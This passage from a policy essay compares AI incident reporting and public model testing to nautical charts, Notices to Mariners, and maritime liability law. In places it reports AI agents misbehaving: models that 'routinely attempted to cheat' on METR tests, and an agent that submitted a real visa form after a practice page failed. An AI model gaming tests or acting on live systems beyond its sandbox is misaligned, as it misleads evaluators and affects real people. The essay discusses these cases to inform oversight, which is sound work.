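6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which knew for days that it had been attacked but not whose agents were responsible. The third would have kept OpenAI from choosing which 18 days the investigators could examine.

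The last recommendation comes closest to a Notice to Mariners, which warns mariners about reported hazards. Under European law, a developer must tell the AI Office about a serious incident and any corrective measures, but GovAI points out that nobody has to pass the lessons on to other developers.

### Objections to reporting everything

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the state's narrow rule, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. An office with a few AI specialists could receive so many trivial reports that it misses an important one.

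The number of control incidents so far doesn't justify this fear. More than 80 cases at one large developer would keep a small team busy, but UKHO issues more notices than that in an ordinary week. Near-misses are a bigger problem. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a large company may run millions of tests. Reporting each attempt separately would be pointless, but a company could send a monthly summary of near-misses by type, together with the number of agent runs. The number of runs is needed to distinguish a careless company from a busy one. Eighty losses of control in 80,000 runs is a rate of one in a thousand, while eighty in eight million is one in 100,000.

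The objection about lawsuits is more serious. Hoefer says that a candid report may show what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is just what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. But the facts in a report can still hurt the company that wrote it. California's complaint against OpenAI used the company's own count of incidents against it, though the complaint's point was the gap between 80 and 27, which OpenAI could have avoided by publishing the rest.

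Following maritime practice could reduce the conflict. Captains don't have to explain their thinking in a hydrographic note, and an AI company's first report could likewise be limited to what the agent did, which systems it reached and what would prevent a recurrence. An investigator with legal powers would handle questions about what managers knew. Companies would still risk lawsuits, since even a bare description can show negligence, but they could send the urgent and useful information before their lawyers had finished with the rest.

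Broad reporting can also penalise companies that monitor their agents closely, because they will find more incidents than companies that don't, and newspapers will print the totals. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they want cheaper reporting and clear standards for what a report should contain. GovAI's safe harbours would help too, if they protected only companies that reported promptly. An office could also check a sample of each company's logs, so that a company with poor monitoring didn't seem safe just because it reported few incidents.

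Reporting also takes time, and engineers who are trying to stop an agent shouldn't be filling in forms. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report after the emergency, much as a radio warning is followed by a Notice to Mariners.

Even a well-designed rule for developers would miss many hazards, because a company that has released a model with open weights can't see what other people's copies do. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone involved in putting a model to use. California law already requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. But according to a summary by the California Legislature, it also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so someone who reports a hazard may never learn what happened to the report.

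### What would an AI notice correct?

A Notice to Mariners makes sense because there is a chart to correct. AI incident databases have no comparable product to correct. A new entry does not require any developer to change anything or prove that it has done so.

The visa forms show what a correction might look like. The notice below is an illustration, with invented numbers.

| Part of the notice | Entry |
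|---|---|
| Number and status | 12(P)/26, preliminary |
| Who should act | Anyone testing agents that can use the live web |
| Hazard | When a practice form failed to load, an agent found the real one and submitted it |
| Change to make | Block all websites except an approved list, and stop the test if the practice page doesn't load |
| Quality of the evidence | Developer's own account, not independently checked |
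| Previous notice for this kind of test | 7/26 |

Other developers could act on such a notice without knowing which company was at fault. If Anthropic had spotted the first applications in May and issued one, it might also have avoided repeating the problem in August.

The October guidance is a good candidate for correction by notice, because the agencies labelled it version 1.0 and expect the details to change. It already advises testers to limit agents to approved websites where possible, so a notice could add the instruction about failed pages. Free testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect may be a better candidate, because its maintainers can build a correction into the next release and testers receive it when they update.

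Published evaluations also need corrections. If a tester had reported that a sandbox was secure, and the Hugging Face breach showed that the finding no longer held, a notice could withdraw it by number. Safety datasets could gain a new test based on each incident, so that a developer could find out whether its next model would also look for the real form.

Many entries in the incident databases would produce no notice. The police officers who tracked women with licence-plate readers were misusing a system that worked as designed, so the remedy lies with the police and the courts. Databases that include such cases are valuable for research and lawmaking, so governments would need them as well as a notice service, which could be much smaller.

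Correcting a model is harder than correcting a chart. A navigator only has to mark a rock in the right place, but a developer who trains a model not to submit real forms has to test it again to learn whether the training worked, and the training may have changed something else. Most AI notices should therefore call for changes to what surrounds the model, such as its permissions, monitoring and internet access. A company can make those changes in an afternoon, and an auditor can check them afterwards, much as a port inspector checks the correction numbers in the margin of a chart.

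## Paying for the service

When the UK Hydrographic Office sells a paper chart, part of the price pays for future corrections. A new edition replaces the chart after about seven years, so the office counts that part of the price as income over seven years. In March 2026 it had £7.4 million of this income still to count, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Publishing an AI evaluation creates a similar obligation, because models and testing methods change and somebody will have to pay for the retest.

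### An office that lives on sales

UKHO is a trading fund, a government body that must cover its costs from its own income, and it belongs to the Ministry of Defence. In the year to March 2026 it took in £233.8 million, of which £215.7 million came from commercial customers and £18.1 million from defence work. It made a profit of £19.3 million and declared a dividend of £12.5 million to the ministry. Digital products bring in 90% of its commercial income. Customers license them for three months to a year, so they pay largely to stay up to date.

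British taxpayers help pay for charting because the government funds the civil surveys of home waters. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency manages that money and hires survey companies. The UK Hydrographic Office (UKHO) helps to plan the work, checks the data and puts the results on charts, according to its *National Report 2026* (2026). In its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020/21* (2021), UKHO fairly described itself as self-funded, "at no additional expense to the taxpayer".

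The UK uses taxes to survey its own waters and chart sales to produce the charts. The Maritime & Coastguard Agency's *UK Civil Hydrography Programme* puts the area to survey at more than 720,000 square kilometres. The yearly budget is only £5.4 million, according to *Cost Benefit Analysis of Seabed Mapping*, a study for UKHO by the consultancy Eunomia. Chart sales also help pay for some surveying abroad, alongside other government money and funds from development banks.

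The dividend would cover the home survey budget more than twice over. UKHO paid £160 million in dividends in the eight years to March 2026. The 2019/20 dividend, £41.8 million, was larger than that year's profit. It fell to £12.5 million in 2022/23, when the office and the ministry decided to invest in digital navigation instead, according to the UK Hydrographic Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2022/23* (2023). The ministry may have had good uses for the money, but a profitable chart business clearly doesn't lead to complete surveys by itself. Surveyors have mapped only 27% of the sea around Britain to modern standards with high confidence, and only 2% if the total includes the waters of the Overseas Territories.

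Sales income gives the office some independence, since it doesn't have to ask Parliament for its running costs every year. Its customers also want accurate charts. But two customers, perhaps distributors, provided 39% of its revenue in 2025/26, and the office lists among its main risks that competitors could damage its profits and leave its owner with higher costs. That year it beat its operating profit target by more than 80% and met its safety target with the minimum, four of six measures. These results are a good reason to give a trading body safety targets and not let profit make up for missing them, though one year doesn't prove that the office puts profit before safety.

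This way of paying works because the law requires large ships to carry charts, and about 90% of those trading internationally use UKHO's products. Nobody has to buy an AI evaluation, and its results are much easier to pass on than a chart subscription. A bank that has paid to learn that a model leaks customers' data can tell another bank in one sentence. An AI testing office probably could not support itself for long by selling its results.

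### Free charts and free satellite images

In the United States, Congress funds NOAA's surveys and charts, and anyone can download the electronic charts for free, as in New Zealand. But charts are of little use where nobody has measured the depth, and survey coverage depends on how much the legislature will spend.

Free data also has a hidden cost, because the taxes that fund it discourage some work and trade. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Increased Production and Improved Availability of Marine Geospatial Data* (Fjose, Høiseth-Gilje and colleagues, 2016) follows a Norwegian finance ministry rule that counts every 100 kroner of tax-funded spending as costing society 120 kroner. This extra cost affects the choice between charging for data and giving it away.

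Suppose a digital chart costs £200,000 to make and nothing to copy. A thousand shipowners would each gain £300 from it, and a thousand yacht owners would each gain £100. If the office charges £200, the shipowners' payments cover the cost, but the yacht owners don't buy the chart and lose £100,000 of benefit between them. If taxes fund the chart, everybody gets it, but raising the money costs society an extra £40,000. Giving the chart away is therefore better by £60,000. If each yacht owner would gain only £30, charging would lose £30,000 of benefit and would be better by £10,000.

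The decision therefore depends on how many people a price keeps away, and how much they would have gained. Landsat, a series of American satellites that photograph the Earth's land, offers some evidence. The US Geological Survey sold the images until 2008, when it made them free. People then downloaded far more than they had ever bought, so the price had evidently kept many users away. Downloads overstate the gain, since a researcher may download many free images and use only a few. Still, people who could not pay for the images had been getting no benefit from satellites that taxpayers had already funded.

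Large ships must have charts, so their operators would buy them at almost any reasonable price. AI evaluations are more like Landsat images, which users can do without. A school or small hospital choosing a model can skip the evaluation if it costs money, and is less able than a large bank to run its own tests. Any price high enough to matter to the tester's budget would probably deter many of the users who most need the results.

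Charging can also make it more expensive to collect the data. In the early 1990s, Australian port authorities gave their survey results to the navy's hydrographic office for free. In the Australian Department of Defence's *An Economic Analysis of the Benefits of the RAN Hydrographic Programme* (1992), the economist John Coochey expected them to ask for money if the office adopted a stricter user-pays policy. AI testers rely on similar goodwill, since developers lend them models and researchers contribute tests for free. Some of those contributors would surely want a share of the revenue if the tester began to sell the results.

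### Ordnance Survey's mixture

Ordnance Survey, which maps Great Britain, is a state-owned company under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also houses UK AISI. The government pays for public bodies to use Ordnance Survey's data under a contract called the Public Sector Geospatial Agreement. The company also sells detailed data to businesses and walking maps to the public, and since 2010 it has given away a range of less detailed maps as open data. Its revenue was £198.7 million in the year to March 2026, and it generated £25.5 million in cash before paying any dividend, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026).

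The public contract lets Ordnance Survey keep mapping places where few businesses would buy a map. Having several sources of income also makes its revenue steadier. A weak property market held back commercial sales that year, but total revenue still grew, mainly because the company was setting up a register of underground pipes and cables for the government. Access is less even, because a council can use the detailed map without paying for each use, while a new company has to negotiate a licence. Nick Bolton, the chief executive, concedes that Ordnance Survey must become easier for small firms and start-ups to deal with.

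AI testing could copy parts of this mixture. Government departments could jointly pay a public tester to examine the AI products they buy, which would extend CAISI's existing agreement to support federal purchasing. The tester could publish its general findings free and charge companies for studies of their own unusual uses. A shipping line, for example, might pay to find out whether a model reads cargo manifests correctly. But a centre with a few dozen specialists might put its best people on paid contracts and leave the public tests to whoever was available.

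### Coochey's warning about ratios

Supporters of hydrography often defend its cost with a benefit-cost ratio. In 1992 the head of Australia's naval hydrographic service, Commodore J. W. Leech, commissioned a study from Coochey because nobody had attempted a thorough calculation for Australia. Coochey gathered existing research on shipping, pollution, fishing and the value of a human life, and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the costs, but declined to give a ratio for the whole programme.

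Coochey could calculate a value for one discovery. The navy had been looking for a way through the Great Barrier Reef for its patrol boats and found a channel deep enough for coal ships, now called Hydrographer's Passage. Government economists had estimated how much the channel would save on future coal exports, and Coochey converted their estimate to A$177 million in 1990–91 prices. That would pay the hydrographic programme's direct budget of A$35 million a year for about five years.

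Hydrographer's Passage was a success, but surveyors also put a major effort into looking for another passage south-east of Cape York, where none exists. A ratio for Hydrographer's Passage alone leaves out the cost of such searches. An AI tester could make the same mistake by advertising the one dangerous flaw it found and leaving out the forty evaluations that found little.

*An Economic Evaluation of Hydrographic Charting* (Coochey, 1993) warned other economists that they would soon be pressed for an exact benefit-cost ratio, and that hydrographers would prefer a higher one. Coochey argued that even an honest ratio describes past spending and may be a poor guide to the value of the next survey. It might be worth resurveying a passage after five years, but not after a week. A Canadian study had found benefits of between 9 and 12 times the cost by asking chart users how they would manage if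 the charts had never existed. Coochey objected that this didn't show what another year's work would be worth.

He also remarked that it would be embarrassing if similar countries arrived at very different ratios, and they later did. The consultancy Deloitte put the return on Australian seabed mapping at 313 to 1 in 2021, while Eunomia's figure for Britain is 86 to 1.

### How Eunomia reached £86 for every £1

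Eunomia estimated the benefits of seabed mapping for one year, in 2023 prices. For most industries it used a simple formula:

benefit = industry's yearly output × share that depends on seabed mapping

Shipping and ports produced £12.5 billion, and Eunomia credited 25% of that, or £3.1 billion, to mapping. Offshore energy produced £11.9 billion, of which Eunomia credited 30%, or £3.6 billion, to mapping. These two industries account for three quarters of the total benefit of £8.9 billion. Eunomia then divided the total by £103 million, its estimate of annual spending on mapping, which it based mainly on the turnover of private survey companies.

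The shares are the weakest part. They rest largely on 19 interviews of about half an hour each. When somebody from the dredging industry said it depended 100% on surveys, Eunomia put the figure at 50%, which was sensible but still a guess. A port also depends on its cranes, tugs and pilots. If somebody asked the same question about each of them, the shares could easily add up to several times the port's output.

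Another problem with the ratio is that the £103 million covers one year of work, while ships in 2023 relied on soundings taken over many decades. If all surveying had stopped that January, ships would still have had the old charts, and most of the £8.9 billion in benefits would have remained. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that spending an extra £1 on surveying would bring in £86.

It also doesn't show that the government should spend more. Oil and wind companies already commission detailed surveys of their own sites because doing so is profitable. Eunomia found that they often keep the data to themselves for commercial reasons, so different companies measure the same seabed. This duplication is a better argument for making them share data than for increasing the public survey budget.

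Safety is the main reason governments publish charts, but preventing deaths and oil spills accounts for less than 1% of the benefits Eunomia estimated. It estimated that out-of-date charts would cause 5% more deaths from groundings, and valued the deaths that good charts prevent at £72,100 a year. It counted oil spills separately, at £45 million. The grounding of the Queen Elizabeth 2 cost over $60 million but killed nobody, so preventing it would have added nothing to the estimate for deaths.

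Eunomia acknowledges that its shares are uncertain and gives a range of 33 to 178 for the ratio. It calculated that range by putting lower and higher numbers into the same formula, so the range doesn't cover the possibility that the formula is wrong. Fjose and colleagues had already criticised earlier studies for crediting mapping with a share of whole industries, because any particular share is so hard to justify.

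### Why faster mapping lost money in Norway

Norway's Hydrographic Service commissioned a narrower and more useful study from two consultancies, Menon Economics and DNV GL. At the existing pace, surveyors would need 35 years to finish mapping the coastal zone with modern equipment. The consultants compared that with finishing sooner, so they only had to value the extra years in which people would have good maps.

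| Years to finish | Net value of the effects they could price (million kroner) | Growth in fish farming needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −339 | 0.24% |
| 20 | −450 | 0.27% |
| 15 | −611 | 0.31% |
| 10 | −874 | 0.39% |

The consultants put a money value on two benefits, fewer accidents and savings for public bodies that would otherwise pay for their own surveys. Counting only these, every faster plan cost more than it returned. The largest benefit they could not reliably value was to fish farming. Depth data improve forecasts of the ocean currents that carry salmon lice from farm to farm, and the government allows the industry to grow only if it keeps the lice under control. The consultants therefore calculated how much fish farming would have to grow for each plan to break even. They thought growth of 0.24% was likely and recommended the 25-year plan.

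They advised against surveying faster, since unmanned boats and better software would soon make the work cheaper. They also warned that military secrecy would reduce the benefits. Norway's armed forces classified depth data more detailed than a 50-metre grid, so fish farmers, for example, would gain little from detailed surveys because they weren't allowed to see them.

The study's weakness is that its recommendation depends on a benefit nobody had measured, but readers can see exactly which number they have to believe. It is also reassuring that a hydrographic office paid for a study that found a loss on all the effects the consultants could price.

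### What governments spend on AI testing

CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The centre will lose a third of its budget when the loan ends unless another source replaces that money.

| Budget | Amount | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | About $15 million | In place |
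| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Through committee |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft |
| UK AISI | Almost six times CAISI's, so a little under $90 million | In place |

The $20 million in the first bill was the most that a House procedural rule allowed it to authorise for the agency, not an estimate of what the work requires. Some members wanted to amend the bill to bring the sum closer to $100 million, but the rule prevented this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Even that isn't certain, because an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to vote for the money separately.

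Britain spends far more than the United States on testing AI models, most of which come from American companies. Some of the benefit goes to Americans, who use the same models after the developers have fixed the faults that UK AISI found. They do not pay for this testing, so Congress has less reason to fund its own centre.

### What would the testing have to achieve?

No published benefit-cost study of public AI evaluation seems to exist. Esposito and Zhang's economic model of benchmarks doesn't estimate what a public testing centre is worth. Eunomia's method would be easy to apply, but the result would be almost meaningless because it wouldn't depend on whether the centre had ever found a fault. If AI products brought in $100 billion a year and an analyst credited 1% of that to safety testing, a centre costing $15 million would appear to return 67 times its budget.

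The Norwegian method suits AI better because a sceptic can say which of its numbers is too high, which is harder to do with a single ratio. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million would cost another $85 million a year, or $102 million if Norway's 20% allowance for the cost of taxation is about right for America. If a major cyberattack carried out with AI would do $10 billion of damage, the larger budget would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such an attack by about one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. These numbers are only illustrative.

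Testing lowers that chance only if somebody acts on the results, and its benefit also depends on when the developer would have found the fault anyway. If the developer would have found it a week later, the public tester has added a week of protection. UK AISI and CAISI could collect evidence on both points fairly cheaply by asking developers, for each fault they report, whether the developer already knew of it and how long the repair took. Developers might exaggerate what they already knew, so they should record their own findings before they see the tester's.

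The Norwegian argument for waiting only partly applies to AI. Automated testing will probably become cheaper, which is a reason not to commit a large budget to today's methods for ten years. But while the seabed can still be surveyed when the price falls, a model that goes untested this year may have caused harm or gone out of use before a cheaper test arrives.

### Taxes, fees and donations

Taxes are the simplest way to pay for results that everybody may read. Tax funding doesn't deter users as fees can, and the tester has no customers to please. The government has a conflict of interest, though, because it may want to promote its own AI companies or punish one it dislikes. The US administration didn't need to cut CAISI's budget to stop it from publishing its assessments in June 2026. A grant for several years would help protect the tester from budget cuts, but not from an order to stop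 publishing.

Charging developers fees seems fair, since the companies that create the risk would pay to have it examined. Hydrography offers no precedent for this, because the ships that use charts pay for them, not whoever creates the hazard. If a developer can choose its tester and negotiate the price, a tester that reports an embarrassing fault may lose the next contract. A compulsory levy would avoid much of this problem. The nearest maritime example is the compulsory dues for English lighthouses. An AI levy could likewise have a rate set by law, and a developer would owe the same amount whether its model did well or badly. In an industry with sales of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise the $100 million in the larger proposal.

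A levy also has problems. The tester's income would rise and fall with the industry's sales, so it would lose money if its findings persuaded people to use less AI. Companies that paid would expect a say in how the tester spent the money. The developers of the Chinese models that dominate CAISI's published assessments would be hard to bill. Either American companies would pay for tests of their foreign competitors, which they might welcome, or the centre would drift towards testing only models whose developers paid. A levy would also need a law, because developers now submit their models voluntarily and might stop if they were billed for it.

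Donations can pay for work that neither governments nor companies want done, and a foundation can act much faster than Congress. But donors choose the subjects. A donor who fears engineered viruses may pay for a dozen biology tests and none on fraud. Donors may also own shares in an AI company, or want the results to support a campaign for stricter laws. Grants also end, which is a serious problem for a service that has to retest and correct what it has published.

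Taxes should therefore pay for the tests that a government publishes. A levy could supplement taxes once developers are legally required to provide their models. Donations are best suited to funding checks on the public tester's work, because a critic is more useful if the government can't cut off its money. Every published result should name who paid for it. Transformer's article on CAISI's budget, for example, mentions a policy director at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and discloses in the next sentence that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main source of money.

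## Giving the results legal force and settling who is liable

Britain's hydrographic office published its first chart in 1800, but governments did not agree until 1968 that every ship must carry charts.

### Two duties in one treaty

IMCO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1968) requires all ships to carry "adequate and up-to-date charts", notices to mariners, tide tables and any other publications the voyage needs. IMCO, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), is the United Nations agency responsible for the convention, known as SOLAS. Governments put the same rule in the 1974 version of SOLAS, which came into force in 1980.

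Governments accepted a matching duty much later. In 1983 IMO passed a non-binding resolution inviting them to survey their waters, according to IMO's *Hydrographic data, nautical charts and nautical publications*. The duty took effect on 1 July 2002 with a revised chapter V of the treaty. Under regulation 9, in IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V* (2002), governments undertake to arrange surveys, publish charts and issue notices that keep the charts up to date. The words "as far as possible" qualify both the surveying and the corrections, so a poor country with a long coast can leave much of that coast unsurveyed without breaking the treaty. Regulation 4 is firmer, requiring a government that learns of a danger from any reliable source to promptly tell the people concerned.

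Two other regulations now cover the duties of ships. Regulation 19 requires ships of every size to have charts for planning and following their route. Regulation 27, which *Australia MO21* (2021) restates, requires the charts to be adequate and up to date. Warships are exempt, and each government decides how far to apply these rules to fishing vessels and small ships.

The 2002 text also requires nautical charts to come from a government or an institution that a government has authorised. An earlier draft's definition would have let anyone produce one without government control, and the IHO worked to have it removed. Another proposal would have admitted private charts if a certifying body approved them, but its opponents doubted that a private publisher could keep such charts corrected. In Britain, *The Merchant Shipping (Carriage of Nautical Publications) Regulations 1998* (1998) had been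 less strict, accepting another publisher's chart if it had a similar scale to the official one and equivalent detail.

### What an old chart costs a shipowner

An inspector who finds uncorrected charts on a foreign ship can hold it in port until the master corrects them, and the ship earns nothing while it waits. National rules add penalties, as the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1* notes for Britain. But a shipowner may lose far more in a private dispute after an accident.

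The Danish Geodata Agency's *Laws & Regulations* states that a vessel without updated charts is not seaworthy under international and Danish rules. Seaworthy means fit for the intended voyage, and a great deal of money can depend on whether a ship meets that standard. On 18 May 2011, the container ship CMA CGM Libra left Xiamen, China, for Hong Kong and ran onto an uncharted shoal outside the buoyed channel. The crew had a Notice to Mariners warning that the chart was unreliable there, but had not added the warning to the chart.

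The shipowners declared general average. Under this old rule, everybody with property at risk shares the cost of saving it, in proportion to what each had at stake. If a ship worth $60 million carries cargo worth $40 million, and the rescue costs $10 million, the cargo owners owe $4 million. Some of the Libra's cargo owners refused to pay, arguing that a defective passage plan had made the ship unseaworthy (Tan, 2021, in *QCR Winter 2021*, a bulletin from a shipowners' insurer).

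Under the Hague Rules, which govern many contracts for carrying goods by sea, a shipowner isn't responsible for careless navigation but must take proper care to make the ship seaworthy before it leaves. In *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the crew's bad passage plan was careless navigation or made the ship unseaworthy. The judges unanimously found for the cargo owners. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains that an uncorrected chart, like a defective plan, is an attribute of the ship and makes it unseaworthy.

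The shipowner's insurer may also refuse to pay. Under Britain's Marine Insurance Act 1906, an insurer that covers a ship for a period of time need not pay for a loss due to unseaworthiness if the owner knowingly sent the ship out in that state. ITIC's *Liability Exposure for Hydrographic Surveyors*, an insurer's guide, points out that the chart in use at the time then becomes important evidence. These rules make the duty to correct charts largely self-enforcing, because cargo owners and insurers have their own reasons to look for a missing correction.

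### When the light is out or the chart is wrong

On 1 October 1951 the tug Navajo ran aground on Chandeleur Island, near the mouth of the Mississippi, and seawater caused $62,659.70 of damage to the fertiliser on its barge. The companies involved blamed the Coast Guard because the island's light had failed. They alleged that a petty officer had not properly examined the outdoor wiring on 7 September, and that nobody had checked the light since.

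The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private person. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the government argued that this didn't cover running a lighthouse, because private persons don't run them. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Coast Guard need not have provided a light at all, but once it had done so and sailors had come to rely on it, it had to take care to keep the light working, to find out if it went out, and then to repair it or warn ships. The court sent the case back to determine whether the Coast Guard had in fact been careless. The dissenters noted that navigators had been told the light was "unwatched".

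Sixteen years later a court applied similar reasoning to a chart. In February 1964 the tug Abbie-R anchored two barges off Port Tampa in Florida. When the crew returned the next day, one anchor had caught on something, and they broke a natural gas pipeline trying to free it. The explosion damaged the tug and both barges and injured the mate.

The pipeline had been there since 1962, and the dates on the chart decided the case:

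| Date | What the government issued |
|---|---|
| 17 December 1962 | 13th edition of the chart, without the pipeline (the one on the tug) |
| 16 March 1963 | Notice to Mariners announcing the pipeline |
| 20 July 1963 | Date on a stamp certifying the tug's copy as corrected, although it still lacked the pipeline |
| 16 September 1963 | 14th edition of the chart, with the pipeline |
| 19 October 1963 | Notice announcing the new edition and declaring the old one obsolete |

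The government admitted that the stamp was false. The trial court made it pay a quarter of the damages and left the rest to the tug's owner. In the appeal, *De Bardeleben Marine Corp. v. United States of America*, Chief Judge Brown (1971) agreed that the government owed mariners due care in preparing charts. He reasoned that the government knows ships will rely on its charts and that courts expect them to. American courts had been treating ships with missing or obsolete charts as unseaworthy since at least the 1930s, long before SOLAS mentioned charts.

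The government still won, because Brown held that its duty for a faulty chart ends when a prudent shipowner would have received the notice of a corrected one. The explosion came 16 weeks after the October notice, which was ample time. If the explosion had happened in August 1963, the government would probably have had to pay something for the false stamp, although the tug's owner had also received the March notice.

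### The notice that Canada forgot

Canadian courts used to make it harder for shipowners to win such claims. In 1974 the tanker Golden Robin was following the recommended track into Dalhousie, New Brunswick, when it sheered away from a shoal and struck a rock. Two Notices to Mariners had each marked a single shallow spot north of the track, but surveys showed that the shoal extended across the track. Addy (1980), in *Warwick Shipping Limited v. The Queen*, found the notices negligent and misleading but dismissed the claim. The government was liable only if one of its employees personally owed the ship a duty, and he held that they owed duties only to the Crown.

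The law had changed by the time the owners of the Clipper Adventurer sued for about US$13.5 million over its 2010 grounding on a known Arctic shoal. Harrington (2017), in *Adventurer Owner Ltd v. Her Majesty the Queen in Right of Canada*, held that no official had a duty to search for shoals, but that coast guard and hydrographic staff had to warn mariners once they knew of one.

Accident investigators had reported that the hydrographic service found no opportunity to survey the shoal in 2009, but the judge found that a team had measured the shoal that year with professional equipment. One of the hydrographers drafted a permanent Notice to Mariners, which the service approved in February 2010 and should have issued by June. The draft never reached the next department, and nobody noticed because the service had no system for tracking drafts. The judge accepted that the ship would not have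 grounded if the notice had gone out.

The owners still lost, because Canadian regulations also required masters to correct their charts from the coast guard's Notices to Shipping. The 2007 notice was still in force, and it had discharged the duty to warn. The owners also had to pay the government's costs of preventing pollution, about C$445,000 plus interest. They appealed, asking to split the blame equally. Gauthier (2018), in *Adventurer Owner Ltd. v. Her Majesty the Queen in Right of Canada*, dismissed the appeal, holding that missing an internal deadline doesn't settle whether somebody was negligent.

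This seems lenient. A former head of Germany's hydrographic department testified that Canada had not publicised the old notice adequately and was in breach of SOLAS. Harrington doubted this, and added that a breach would have made no difference because Canada had never made regulation 9 part of its own law. The treaty's duties therefore have much less force for governments than for captains. A government may owe nothing if it forgets to issue a correction, even though a captain who neglects one may lose the ship's insurance.

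### What AI developers have to do

AI law has no such pair of duties. No treaty obliges governments to evaluate models, and no law in the EU or the United States obliges a hospital or bank to consult a public evaluation before using a model. Apart from the rules on reporting incidents, the main duties require developers, rather than a public agency, to examine their models.

The EU AI Act goes furthest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can require access to a model to evaluate it, tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model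 withdrawn from the market if necessary. Like a tonnage limit for ships, the threshold is easy to check, but some small models will be more dangerous than some large ones.

California's SB 53 is more like a rule about passage plans. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The New York and Illinois laws will also cover such developers from 2027.

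California doesn't prescribe the tests or set a limit on acceptable risk, so a developer that publishes an undemanding framework and follows it may comply. The owners of the CMA CGM Libra could not have defended themselves by showing that the crew followed the passage plan, because the court judged the plan by what a prudent navigator would have prepared.

Testing by CAISSI remains voluntary, and no general federal law requires developers to fix the problems the centre finds. However, a buyer such as a government department can make fixing them a condition of a contract.

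### The White House Accord

The newest American commitments are voluntary too. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided what they should check.

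A company that misses the December deadline will break a public promise but no law. American authorities can still sue a company for misleading the public, as California's attorney general is already doing to OpenAI over safety. But a prosecutor would have to show that the company deceived people, which is much harder than showing that a chart lacks a correction.

Shipping offers two precedents for these auditors. Governments decided that private certification wasn't enough for charts, but for hulls and engines they rely heavily on classification societies, which are private bodies that shipowners pay to inspect their ships. Shipowners can't easily do without the societies' certificates, because insurers and charterers ask for them. An AI company could dismiss a strict auditor with few consequences unless its insurers or large customers insisted on seeing the audit. The government or the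 companies could make a published audit a condition of insurance and large contracts.

### Who pays if a favourable result is wrong?

Suppose CAISSI reports that a model rarely gives dangerous medical advice. A hospital buys the model, then has to replace it at great expense because the testers scored the answers carelessly. *Indian Towing* would seem to help the hospital, since the centre chose to publish the result and the hospital relied on it.

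But the Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the buyers of a house had relied on a federal agency's careless appraisal, and the Supreme Court held that this exclusion barred their claim. A favourable evaluation looks much like that appraisal. The tug's owner at Tampa avoided the exclusion only because he sued under a separate statute for maritime claims, and Brown refused to read the exclusion into it. The hospital has no such statute to sue under. Patients who suffered physical injury might have a better chance, because some courts have read the exclusion more narrowly in such cases.

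The Act also excludes claims about discretionary decisions, probably including the centre's choice of which models and dangers to test. It excludes claims for libel, slander and interference with contracts too, so a developer that loses sales because of a critical report would also struggle to sue.

Private auditors have different protection. In the Tampa case, the government cited the usual American rule that the publisher of a careless map or treatise isn't liable to the general public. The rule has exceptions, for instance when the publisher gave the information to a particular person, knew its purpose and meant to influence what that person did. Brown thought the rule made sense for publishers, who could never afford to compensate everyone who might read them, but not for a government whose charts sailors are expected to use. An AI auditor is closer to the publisher. The company that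 hired it could sue for breach of contract, but a hospital that only read the report probably could not.

British judges have protected classification societies in a similar way. A society's surveyor let a damaged ship, the Nicholas H, continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. One of its reasons was that societies facing such claims might become more defensive in their work.

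At present, a user who relies on a careless but favourable evaluation will usually bear the loss or have to recover it from the developer. Brown's rule divides the loss more fairly by keeping the tester responsible until a correction reaches a careful user. The rule worked at Tampa because the government sent out notices every week and tug owners were expected to read them. AI users have no such routine, so a public tester would need at least a register of current and withdrawn results, and a way to alert everyone who had signed up, before it could claim that a correction had ended its responsibility.

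### Would a public tester say less?

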